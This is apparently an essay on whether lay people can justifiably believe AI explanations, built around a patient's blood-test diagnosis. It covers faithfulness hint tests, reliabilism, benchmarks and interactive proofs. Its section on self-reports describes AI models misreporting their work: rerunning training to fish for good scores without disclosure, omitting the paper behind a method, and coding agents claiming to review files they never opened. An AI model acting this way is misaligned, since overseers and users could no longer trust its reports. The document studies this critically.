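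Some of the bias comes from the user. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) tested language models on questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each paired with an answer that somebody had supposedly endorsed. In the medical questions, the endorsers ranged from students to board-certified physicians. The higher the endorser's rank, the more a correct endorsement raised the models' accuracy and the more often a wrong one misled them. Models also grew more confident in the errors that high-ranking endorsers had led them into. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were about as susceptible as the others. A patient who mentions that their doctor suspects iron deficiency may therefore get an argument that seems independent but repeats the doctor's opinion. The patient can partly guard against this by asking again in a new conversation without mentioning the doctor.

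Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, and users already build them up informally. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that always underestimates how long a cycle will take, which its owner can learn to allow for. A chatbot's errors are harder to learn because its reliability varies from one request to another. The patient may have had good answers from it about recipes and train times, but these are poor evidence of its reliability on blood tests. Published tests on medical questions would be better evidence, but Magnus (2025) objects in *On trusting chatbots* that companies alter their models between conversations, so last month's results may not hold today.

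### Attempts to apply the criteria to language models

DuVall and Magnus each apply a list of criteria like these and reach nearly opposite conclusions. DuVall combines Goldman's criteria with those of two later philosophers, Carlo Martini and Thomas Grundmann, and finds that a language model can in principle meet eight of the eleven. These eight include a good track record, approval by specialists, consistency, the ability to teach and an awareness of what one does not know. On the other three, DuVall finds that quick replies do not help to identify an expert model, no model is free of bias, and a model is probably not the kind of thing that can join the scientific community. DuVall holds that an expert who meets even one criterion is at least minimally credible, and concludes that a model can be a credible expert in a particular field.

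Magnus considers five methods that people use to judge claims online: the authority of the source, an expert style, plausible content, the source's accuracy on things the reader already knows, and agreement between several sources. None of them gives a reader good reason to believe a chatbot, although absurd content is still a good reason to reject an answer. In one of Magnus's tests, ChatGPT 3.5 gave a fairly good account of a well-known argument in the philosophy of science and then got a related but obscure thesis flatly wrong. A reader who knew the argument and judged ChatGPT by that account would have been misled about the thesis.

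DuVall and Magnus disagree less than they seem to, because DuVall asks whether a model could have the properties on the list, while Magnus asks whether a reader who sees only the output can tell. The patient is in that reader's position, and although a model may have a good record in haematology, that does not help someone who has not seen the record. Some of DuVall's criteria are also hard for a lay person to apply. A patient who knows nothing about a subject cannot easily tell whether a good teacher has taught them something true or something false. DuVall reports Grundmann's example of phrenology, the false theory that the shape of the skull reveals character, which people taught successfully.

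Some of Magnus's pessimism reflects the chatbots of 2023. Magnus argued that a chatbot cannot be an authority because it has only a model of language, with no independent connection to the world. Magnus describes two lawyers whom a judge fined for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the cases were real, ChatGPT replied that it had checked legal databases, but it had no access to them. Newer systems can search for sources, and DuVall reports that GPT-5.2 links to the pages where it found an answer. Readers can follow those links, so the argument about authority is weaker now.

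Kim (2024), in *Can AI become an Expert?*, links expert judgement to complex social connections and spontaneous dialogue, and defends this view against the objection that people already recognise AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an expert. The patient does not need to settle this dispute, because a system can be an authority for a lay person without being an expert.

### Whether fluent explanations show competence

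Clear writing is a weaker sign of knowledge in a language model than in a person. Magnus borrows a distinction from Harry Collins and Robert Evans between being able to talk like a specialist and being able to contribute to the field, which helps explain why. Someone who learns to talk like a physicist usually picks up some physics on the way. A language model learns the style directly from specialists' writing, so it can talk like a specialist without being able to contribute to the field.

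Peskoff and Stewart (2023), in *Credible without Credit*, asked ten specialists in science and culture to assess two early chatbots' answers to 100 questions written by experts. The answers were consistently coherent and concise, but their accuracy was mixed. Models have become much more accurate since then, so a fluent answer is now more likely to be right. But fluency still does little to help a reader pick out the remaining wrong answers, because those are fluent too.

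AI explanations may stay polished even when the model is instructed to make them less so. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares models' reasoning with that of students who spoke their thoughts while solving problems. The students' kind of reasoning tends to be fragmented and uncertain, but the paper's full title describes the models as "Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident". Failing to imitate an unsure student is different from hiding one's own uncertainty, but the result suggests that the patient may not hear the hesitation that often marks a weak explanation from a human.

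People may not take any of this into account. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites evidence that people can trust an AI output just because it comes with an apparent explanation, even if the explanation is random and unrelated to the output.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

Someone who believes an explanation because the explainer has expertise assumes that the explainer used that expertise on this question, and a sound medical argument does not show that it did. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and they often test for this by planting hints in the question.

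*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes one such test. A model answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask it again, adding a line saying that a Stanford professor favours a different option, chosen at random from those the model rejected. If the model switches to the professor's option, the hint probably influenced it. Researchers usually call the model's reasoning unfaithful if it supports the new answer without mentioning the professor.

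*Lie to Me* (2026) applies hint tests to reasoning models from several families. Overall faithfulness was 69.7% under one automatic scoring method and 82.6% under another. One method used a language model as judge, and the other combined keyword patterns with a second model. Their results differed by 43 percentage points on hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with people, so the measurement is rather uncertain. In every family, faithfulness was lower for hints that applied social pressure than for hints that involved breaking rules.

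Three models acknowledged the hint almost every time in their thinking, the text they write before the answer, but almost never in the answer itself:

| Model | Hint acknowledged in thinking | Hint acknowledged in answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These rates come from keyword matching, and the paper presents them only as a rough guide to the size of the gap. They also concern questions with planted hints, so they do not show how often ordinary explanations leave out what decided the answer. The gap still matters to the patient, who will probably read the answer but not the thinking. Suppose the patient wrote that their sister, a nurse, suspects iron deficiency, and this remark tipped the model towards that diagnosis. The answer might mention only small red cells, and the patient would then mistake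 the diagnosis for a medical judgement independent of the sister's opinion.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* disputes the usual reading of hint tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching the text for mentions can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. The objection is reasonable, since every explanation leaves something out. But its experiments used three fairly small open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how larger models behave. An omission can also mislead the patient even if the rest of the explanation is faithful, because a patient who doesn't know that the sister's opinion influenced the answer may count that opinion twice.

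### Whether lay people can use the criteria

Levy accepts that Goldman's criteria are the right ones for telling reliable experts from unreliable ones, but argues that a lay person would need expertise to apply them well. For example, a lay person can tell from working brake pads that a mechanic is able to fit them, but not that the old ones needed replacing. In lasting disputes, such as the one over climate change, people with excellent credentials appear on both sides. Each side also accuses the other of having a financial interest, and a lay person cannot easily judge whether research grants distort opinions as much as industry money does.

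Levy compares a lay person who decides between experts to an expert who judges questions in another field, which philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Knowing that a belief came from trespassing undermines the justification for holding it, and he thinks the same applies to the lay person's belief. In his view, people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. People who trust a university also trust the people it gives degrees to, and those who trust a television channel trust the guests it introduces as experts. Someone who starts out trusting the wrong sources can therefore apply the criteria conscientiously and still be misled.

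The objection applies to AI systems too. The patient would have to know what an examination leaves out to know how much a system's high score on it matters. Levy gives ChatGPT as an example of something whose success is easy to observe, because anyone can see when it produces nonsense or nothing at all, but a fluent misdiagnosis is much harder to notice.

Elizabeth Anderson argued that anyone with internet access and basic research skills could use her criteria to judge which scientists to believe. The philosopher Johnny Brennan replied that the people who most need the criteria are the least likely to use them correctly, because people who already hold a wrong opinion lack the knowledge to apply them accurately and have biases that make them resist correction. He discusses William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are causing climate change. Brennan regards Happer as a trespasser,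 an expert who makes judgments outside his own field, but asks how a lay person is supposed to know that. Levy thinks the case is even harder because climate science draws on physics.

Something similar may happen with AI, since people who believe a system almost never makes mistakes have little reason to look up its error rate. Brennan suggests that lay people should also assess themselves. For example, the patient could ask whether they are accepting the diagnosis of iron deficiency because it is less frightening than the alternatives.

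Levy's objection is strongest for long public disputes, in which some people work hard to make bad evidence look good. The patient's question about iron is not such a dispute, and Levy himself allows that the criteria filter out some unreliable testimony and can help with choosing a mechanic. Goldman also answers the claim that lay people only extend trust they already have. Anyone can see that a repair worked or that an eclipse arrived on time. People who have confirmed a few experts' competence in this way can extend that trust to others whom those experts trained or recommended, so their trust begins with something they have checked.

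There is also evidence that people use similar criteria without instruction. *Non experts* (Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo, 2023) compares Goldman's list with Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people assess what others tell them, and the two overlap a good deal. According to Mercier, people consider whether a message is plausible, well argued and accepted by most others, and whether its source had access to the facts, has been right before and has tried to be informative. But Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo add that people depart from this pattern in systematic ways, often along social or cultural lines, so some lay people will judge sources much better than others.

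The criteria can therefore give a lay person some justification. Whether they give this patient enough depends largely on whether anyone has published a relevant test of the system that the patient can find and understand.

### Improving the conditions for trust

Levy would rather change the environment in which people decide whom to trust, so that the signals they already follow become better guides to reliability. He compares this to the growth of trade between strangers. When buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, societies developed other safeguards, including government rules, trade associations and stock exchanges. He suggests measures to give reliable news sources a wider reach and make real experts more prominent than charlatans.

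AI suits this approach in some ways better than human expertise does. Researchers can give every model the same thousand blood tests, and a company can change how its model presents all its answers at once, which nobody can do with doctors. *Credible LLMs* (2025), a set of slides, lists some conditions for credible AI advice. A system should not nudge people towards a particular course of action or tell them what they want to hear, and it should make clear which fields it knows and where reliable information is missing. If systems met these conditions dependably, the patient could treat an expression of doubt as a warning, even without medical training.

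Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, warns that people can manipulate any marker of trustworthiness. Watson doubts that checklists will let the public tell experts from impostors, and recommends trusting relationships with experts in neighbouring fields. A patient who knows a pharmacist or a nurse could show them the system's answer. Watson thinks those without such a contact may have to suspend judgement, which is a hard conclusion for people who use an AI system because they cannot easily see a doctor. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) also looks at how experts and lay people can divide the work of identifying authorities.

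Levy worries that reforms of this kind could give governments or corporations too much power. The company that sells AI explanations also controls many of the signals users judge them by. Outside testers would therefore have to measure how often a system is wrong about blood tests and publish the results in a form patients can use. Patients would still have to trust the testers, but other specialists could check how the testers reached their figures.

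## The view that a good record justifies deference without an explanation

The patient's haemoglobin figure came from a laboratory analyser that printed it without an explanation. The patient believes the number anyway, and so would a haematologist, because such machines are nearly always right. Magnus gives the example of an online shop that lists a product as out of stock. A shopper believes the listing and acts on it, while knowing that such listings are occasionally wrong. If a good record is enough in these cases, it could also be enough for the AI system's diagnosis. On this view, the patient who asked "why?" did not need the answer, because what matters is how often the system is right about blood tests, and deleting the explanation would not change that.

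### Reliability, authority and preemption

Goldman's reliabilism (1979) counts a belief as justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI. On this view, a system can yield justified outputs without understanding or intending anything, as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Whether a machine can be sincere then matters no more than it does for the analyser. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, still think a trustworthy system needs more than a good record, including outputs that people can test and correct.

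Reliabilism in its simplest form has the awkward result that a patient who chose an accurate system by luck is justified in believing it, even if they would have believed an inaccurate one just as readily. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) briefly describes Andrea Ferrario's version, which looks at how users decide that a system is trustworthy. Their confidence is justified if it comes from a way of assessing systems that tends to match how trustworthy the systems are. Reading independent test results would probably qualify, but being impressed by a system's prose would not.

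Neither version covers what the patient should do with an opinion of their own, such as a hunch that a recent infection lowered the haemoglobin. Zagzebski addresses this in *Epistemic Authority* (2012), which defines an authority as someone whom a conscientious person would let stand in for them in trying to reach the truth about a subject. Zagzebski allows that an object could play this part, so the definition does not exclude machines.

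Zagzebski models the account on Joseph Raz's theory of political authority and adopts two of its conditions. The first is content-independence, which means that the reason for accepting the authority's view does not depend on what the view is. The second is preemption. The fact that the authority believes something replaces the lay person's own reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. For example, a driver who stops at a police officer's signal does not weigh it against their own estimate of the traffic.

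The main argument for preemption is that a listener whose source has a better track record than their own will be right most often if they adopt the source's view every time. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the system is right 90% of the time and the patient 60%, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 42 questions in every hundred, and the system will be right on 36 of those. A patient who always defers will be right 90 times, while one who keeps their own opinion in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements will be right only 82 or 83 times.

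These numbers support deference but don't quite support preemption, because the patient's opinion still carries a little information. When it agrees with the system's answer, that answer has about a 93% chance of being right, and when it disagrees, about 86%. A patient who gave both opinions their proper weight would side with the system every time and lose no accuracy. Patients lose accuracy when they give their own opinion too much weight. Ignoring it is a crude way to avoid that mistake, though perhaps a sensible one for people who know they overrate their own judgement.

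Philosophers disagree about preemption even for human authorities. Jäger (2015), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls preemption a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it has problematic results. Keren (2014), in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, accepts preemption but rejects Zagzebski's justification for it, arguing that authority over belief differs in important ways from the authority over action that Raz describes.

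### Lange on artificial authorities

Benjamin Lange applies this debate to AI in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Some accounts of authority require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons. Others, including Rico Hauswald's, require only that it be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange follows Hauswald in thinking that some AI systems may qualify as artificial epistemic authorities. Lange also argues that AI systems already seem so clearly to serve as authorities that we have reason to reject the accounts that require beliefs. This argument is too quick, because a defender of those accounts can reply that people are mistaken to treat the systems as authorities.

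Everyone in this dispute accepts that a machine can be accurate. But Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that high predictive accuracy gives an AI system real expertise or obliges people to rely on it. The thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* places Hauswald among philosophers who revise concepts designed for human beings so that they fit AI.

If artificial authorities exist, Zagzebski's view suggests that users should let their outputs replace the users' own reasons. Lange calls this AI preemptionism and finds it tempting, because a system built for one narrow task does not get tired and may be more accurate than any human expert. But Lange argues that three familiar objections to preemption become more serious with AI:

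- An authority can miss something that the lay person knows. A system's impressive statistics may persuade users that it has already considered everything.
- People who have learned to defer to a misguided authority may be unable to see that it is misguided. AI systems can also control much of what users see, and they do not show the hesitation that might reveal a mistake.
- People who replace their own reasons lose touch with the grounds for their beliefs. A doctor may accept an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case decided it, and stop thinking the case through.

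The worry about losing one's own grounds applies more to the doctor than to the patient, who had hardly any medical grounds to lose. The remark about hesitation fits a program that returns only a verdict on a scan better than it fits a chatbot, which can contradict itself in front of the user. Overlooked information is still a serious danger for the patient, who may know of a relative with thalassaemia and not think to mention it.

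Lange's alternative is a total evidence view, on which the system's output is a weighty reason that users add to their own. Users should withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which someone has validated the system.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
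- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Outside the four situations, the user should believe the system whatever they thought beforehand, which makes the view closer to preemption than its name suggests. Some defenders of preemption have moved towards the same position. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* defends a narrower version of preemption that permits rational disagreement with an authority in a limited range of cases.

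### Whether the patient can tell when to withhold belief

A patient can notice some of these situations more easily than others. They know things about themselves that the system does not, such as a recent blood donation or where their grandparents came from. Lange suggests that users give such facts to the system and ask for an updated assessment. To do this, the patient must suspect that a fact is relevant. Thalassaemia trait runs in families and is more common in some parts of the world, but someone who has never heard of it has no reason to mention their grandparents.

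A patient who asks somebody else can easily notice disagreement, but will find it much harder to judge whether the other source is comparably reliable. A patient who treated every contrary opinion on the internet as comparably reliable would never defer to anything. The patient can learn about recurring errors only if someone has found and published them.

The limits of the field in which the system has been validated are perhaps the hardest to find. Lange thinks few current AI systems would easily qualify as authorities, but that medical imaging programs come close when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and work within a well-defined field. A chatbot that will discuss blood tests, tax and poetry has no such visible boundary.

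Lange's rule can therefore require a patient to withhold belief when the patient cannot know that the rule applies. An externalist can accept this and say that the patient is justified if the system is in fact working within its field, while an internalist will want the patient to have some evidence that it is.

Karnatak and colleagues give the system more responsibility. They point out that a source that is reliable on average can still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in a particular case. They want systems to signal those limits while the user is deciding what to believe, and to tell the user what to do about them, since a general warning that AI makes mistakes applies equally to every answer. For example, the system could advise the patient to have an iron test before taking tablets, because other conditions can look the same. But such a warning helps only if the system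 gives it more often when its answers are wrong than when they are right, which again has to be judged from its record.

### Pritchard's argument from safety

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that generative AI is highly likely to be accurate but concludes that trusting it is not a way to gain knowledge. Pritchard considers trust in people and trust in objects separately.

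Trusting a person as an informant requires at least that they present what they believe to be true. Pritchard borrows an example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution accurately because the job demands it. Pupils can rely on these lessons, but one who discovered that the teacher didn't believe them would feel betrayed. On Pritchard's view, generative AI does not understand its own outputs and so cannot believe them, which makes it a mistake to trust AI as one trusts a person. This does not threaten reliabilists, because they claim only that people can rely on AI in the way the pupils relied on their teacher, and the pupils learned accurate biology.

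Pritchard's argument about objects challenges this view more directly. He holds that relying on an object is appropriate only if the desired outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily have failed to happen. A parachute might open 99% of the time but have a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. It would be reliable but not safe, and nobody should trust it. Knowledge also requires safety. Someone who concludes from the long odds that a lottery ticket has lost may be right but does not know it, because the belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

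Pritchard argues that generative AI is like the parachute. It sometimes invents facts and sources for them, and usually withdraws the claim as soon as a user objects. A confused expert would have been trying to get the answer right, and a liar would probably have defended the falsehood, so Pritchard infers that the system is indifferent to truth. It usually gives true answers because it imitates people who give them, but it could easily have given false ones.

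The parachute example does not separate safety from reliability as clearly as Pritchard needs. A parachute that failed once in a hundred jumps would probably kill a skydiver within 70 jumps, so its low reliability is enough to explain why nobody would use it. Pritchard says that skydivers carry a reserve parachute for safety rather than because the main one is unreliable, but the reserve also makes a fatal failure far less likely.

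A reliabilist could also accept what Pritchard says about knowledge and keep the claim about justification. The ticket holder does not know that the ticket has lost, but would be right to be almost certain of it and foolish to order a new car on the chance that it won. Some philosophers would deny that the holder may believe this outright. Even so, high, well-founded confidence would help the patient decide whether to ask a doctor about iron tablets.

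Pritchard also generalizes rather quickly from some answers to all of them. When a model invents a source on an obscure topic, this shows that that answer was fragile, but not that the model's answer to a common medical question is fragile if it answers correctly however the user words the question. The evidence about images is more worrying for someone who has uploaded a photograph of a laboratory sheet. A system can give very different descriptions of two pictures that look identical to a person, although the study Pritchard cites for this dates from 2019.

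Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. Users who expect errors and check for them can form beliefs safely. But the patient cannot check the step from small red cells to a shortage of iron, so they would need to get that support from a blood test for iron or from someone with medical training.

### Magnus's argument from variability

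Pritchard grants that generative AI is reliable, but Magnus doubts that a chatbot's reliability can be stated in a way that would help a user. Any percentage of true outputs would apply only to a particular chatbot, time, topic, and way of asking. Earlier messages in a conversation can also lead a chatbot into an error it would not have made at the start. When a company corrects an answer that drew public ridicule, the chatbot may have improved in general, or the company may have fixed only that answer.

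Magnus also explains why a reader's spot checks work for ordinary sources but not for chatbots. If an encyclopedia is right about everything a reader already knows, it would be a coincidence if it became unreliable exactly where the reader's knowledge ended, because its articles all come from one editorial process. Magnus thinks nothing comparable connects a chatbot's answers, because the chatbot draws on a jumble of text and has no expertise in the usual sense.

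This rests on Magnus's claim that a chatbot models only discourse, not the world. A chatbot trained on chess games and on conversation about chess might play well for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell a story about Bobby Fischer. Magnus considers an experiment in which a model trained only on records of the board game Othello formed an internal representation of the board. Magnus replies that a chatbot's representation of any such game is part of a much larger model of everything people write, and the rest of that model can interfere with it.

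None of this shows that chatbots are unreliable, and Magnus says the argument does not prove that nobody can trust them. Variation is a reason to keep many narrow records instead of one broad one. A reliabilist can also treat the claim about discourse as a prediction that a system trained on text will do badly on questions the text does not already answer. Recent tests in physics provide evidence about that prediction.

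### A record of 49 out of 50

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A problem would typically take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring fields much longer. Every problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess, and the researchers converted most answers to numbers so that a program could score them. They tested five AI agents (language models with tools for running code), with and without web search.

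| Agent | Correct with web search | Correct without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The researchers at first thought GPT-6 Astra had made several more mistakes. They asked the experts who had supplied those problems, who found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the model's answers proved right. With web search, the model failed only one problem, which no agent solved. The solution to that problem depends partly on wordplay with the question's terms.

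This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system trained on text learns only what people have written. As far as Chandra and colleagues knew, none of the answers was publicly available. But the calculations adapted known methods, and the researchers cannot rule out that some answers had leaked, because the experts had sometimes used AI tools on the problems. The result is still about as strong a case for deference as a lay person could have. Someone who needed one of these answers and could not follow any of the working would have had excellent reason to believe GPT-6 Astra.

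The disputed cases also complicate Lange's advice to reconsider when a comparable authority disagrees. In those cases, the expert who had set the problem disagreed with the model, and the expert was wrong. Reconsidering was still the right response, because it led someone to look again. But a lay person who knew only that the two disagreed would have had to suspend judgement or guess.

The corrections show that a record is only as reliable as its scoring. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts re-graded physics tests and found broken evaluations, with models close to the top of leading benchmarks. So if a patient reads that a system scored 90%, that figure may be too low. Checking only the answers marked wrong can also raise a score unfairly, because a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference solution goes unnoticed. This is unlikely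 to have happened often in TheoPhysEval, because two people or programs would have had to make the same mistake and arrive at the same unguessable number.

Fifty problems are also a small sample, and each agent attempted them only once in each condition. If the problems had been chosen at random from all problems of this kind, a standard 95% confidence interval for GPT-6 Astra's accuracy would run from about 89% to just under 100%.

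*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The best models exceeded 95% accuracy, but the researchers graded only final answers, so the score does not measure the quality of the explanations. Models sometimes reached a correct answer through reasoning that did not support it. A defender of deference to records can welcome this finding, since it suggests that an answer may deserve more confidence than the argument attached to it. It also suggests that a patient who trusts a system's diagnoses because of its record has no equally good reason to repeat its explanations to a friend.

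### When the system reports on its own work

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a study by the research organisation Epoch AI of a very different task. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to each invent a new way of training language models, and gave them 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers then compared the results with those of a method from a recent human paper that neither model had seen.

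Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous assessment, but it also made training much slower. After adjusting for the slowdown, the researchers put the figure at 15%.

Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). It mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all. Both also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the research carefully.

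In a later run, GPT-6 Astra, which had answered 49 of the 50 physics problems, scored highest of the models tested. Its method came from a partial reconstruction of the human paper, which it had probably memorised, and it did not mention the paper. So a model can have an almost perfect record on physics calculations and still give a misleading account of where its idea came from. This is probably partly because each physics answer could be compared with a number, while the write-ups were the model's own description of what it had done and how well it had worked.

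Misleading reports also occur in much simpler work. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of files. The agent left some files unopened in two-thirds of the runs, and in about four out of five of those it did not tell the user. Runs with false claims of this kind missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs where the agent opened every file. A patient who uploads six pages of results and reads that the system has reviewed them all should trust that claim less than the system's record on medical questions might suggest.

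### Choosing the record that applies

Every answer belongs to many classes, and a system can have a different record in each. The diagnosis of iron deficiency belongs to this model's answers as a whole, its answers about medicine, its answers about blood tests, and its answers based on photographs. Reliabilism does not specify how broadly to describe the process behind a belief. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

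Even a record in "theoretical physics" covers too broad a class of problems to be much help in judging a new answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, tested five models on working out what follows when the conditions of a published theory change. Without outside sources, the models completely solved between 18.60% and 74.42% of the problems. These figures are far below 98%, though the comparison is loose because the models, problems and scoring all differed. A reader who knew only that AI is good at physics could not tell which figure to apply to a new answer.

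General rankings are no better a guide. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two that lead its index of overall capability. None met the organisation's standard for its employees. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* warns that success on narrow tasks with easily verified results may not carry over to open-ended research.

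The choice can matter a great deal for the patient. A system might answer "iron deficiency" whenever the haemoglobin is low and the red cells are small. It will be right 95% of the time in a town where 95 of every 100 people with these results are short of iron, but only 60% of the time, with the same explanation, in a town where thalassaemia trait is common and 60 of the 100 are short of iron. A company could truthfully advertise the higher figure to patients in both towns.

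Narrowing the class makes the record more relevant but leaves fewer cases to count. The narrowest possible class contains only this patient's blood test, so it has no record. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest class in which someone independent has scored enough answers, and to lower one's confidence for any known difference between those cases and the new one. A lay person can often see some of these differences, for instance that the published test used an older version of the model, or typed values instead of photographs. But a patient who has never heard of thalassaemia will not know to ask how the system performs on people who carry it.

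## The view that belief should rest on checks the listener can carry out

On this view, a lay person should believe a claim only to the extent that they have tested it in ways a false claim would probably fail. A patient who relies on a system's good record with other people's blood tests still has to judge whether their own test is similar. Checking the new answer directly would avoid that problem. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that people can sometimes test claims they could never have worked out themselves, so a lay person may be able to meet this standard without the explainer's knowledge, though it seems a lot to ask.

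### Interactive proofs

Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls, otherwise identical, have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and has one chance in 1,024 of guessing right ten times in a row. After ten correct answers, the colour-blind person has very good reason to believe that the colours differ, although they still cannot see the difference and nobody has explained it.

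This is a simple interactive proof, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier by answering the verifier's questions. The procedure is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, and complete if the verifier usually accepts a true one. A useful procedure needs both, since a verifier could avoid every falsehood by rejecting all claims, but would then learn nothing. Soundness does not depend on the friend's honesty, because a liar with two identical balls can only guess the answers.

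### A protocol for people who make mistakes

The classical theory assumes that the verifier never slips. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, adapt it to a person who makes mistakes and a language model that sometimes answers badly. In their main example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists everything the schedule must satisfy, such as that a speaker called Lee is not due in two sessions at once. The review then has five steps:

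1. The organiser chooses the highest acceptable probability of accepting a false claim, written δ, and a maximum number of rounds.
2. In each round, the organiser picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records.
3. If a check fails, the organiser rejects the claim at once. If Lee's keynote ends at 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, nothing the model says can rescue the schedule.
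4. If the check passes, the organiser raises a running evidence value, which starts at 1.
5. The organiser accepts the claim when the value reaches 1/δ, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

How much each pass adds depends on two bounds. The false-pass bound, q, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. The execution bound, c, is the lowest probability that the person carries out the check correctly. Zhang and colleagues assume the worst case, that a false claim always passes a bungled check. A false claim then passes with probability at most f = 1 − c(1 − q), and each pass multiplies the evidence value by 1/f.

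Their first theorem gives soundness. If the claim is false, the person will ever accept it with probability at most δ, whatever the model says:

P(accept | false claim) ≤ δ

A gambler who starts with one coin and plays a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20 coins. When the claim is false, the evidence value, like the gambler's money, does not grow on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, the threshold for δ = 5%. The rounds need not be independent, so the bound holds even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

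The second theorem gives completeness and needs one more number, a, the lowest probability that an honest model answers a question adequately. If K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, and a and c are the same in every round, then

P(accept | true claim) ≥ (ac)ᴷ

If the bounds vary from round to round, the values of ac for each round must be multiplied together. Each extra check therefore protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail because someone makes a mistake.

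### Why a clear answer does not count as evidence

The organiser may also ask the model to explain an entry, which uses up a round. The reply can help the organiser decide what to check next, but Zhang and colleagues leave the evidence value unchanged because a false claim could come with an equally clear explanation.

PET implies the opposite. On Leefmann and Lesle's account, the patient who asks "why?" and gets a satisfying answer from a real expert has gained a justification. Under the protocol, the patient's evidence value would still be 1. Leefmann and Lesle consider whether the listener has any doubts left, while the protocol's result depends on how often a false claim would have got through the same questions.

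A satisfying answer rules out some ignorant explainers, but nobody knows how often a system that writes well about almost anything would satisfy the patient when its diagnosis is false. Without knowing this rate, the patient cannot tell how many satisfying answers would be enough to justify believing the diagnosis.

### Checking a matrix product

Multiplying two large matrices, which are grids of numbers, takes a long time. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a quicker way to check someone else's answer. To test the claim that A times B equals C, a person tosses a coin for each column of C and writes down the results as a list of 0s and 1s. They multiply B by this list, then multiply A by the result. Separately, they multiply C by the original list. If C is the right product, the two final lists always match.

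For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose the model's answer, C, has 51 as the last number. If the coins give (1, 1), multiplying that list by B and then A produces (41, 93), while multiplying it by C produces (41, 94), so the check detects the error. If they give (1, 0), both calculations produce (19, 43) and the check misses the error, because the column containing it is multiplied by 0. The check detects the error for two of the four possible lists.

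The same holds for any false product, however large. If a number in C is wrong, at most one of the two results for its column's coin can make the final lists agree in its row, whatever the other coins show. A false product therefore passes the check at most half the time, and the chance that it passes five checks with fresh coin flips is at most 1/32, or about 3%.

Human error changes these figures a little. If a person performs each check correctly 98% of the time, then f = 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.51. Assuming that the model always answers adequately, the guarantees are:

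| Checks | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
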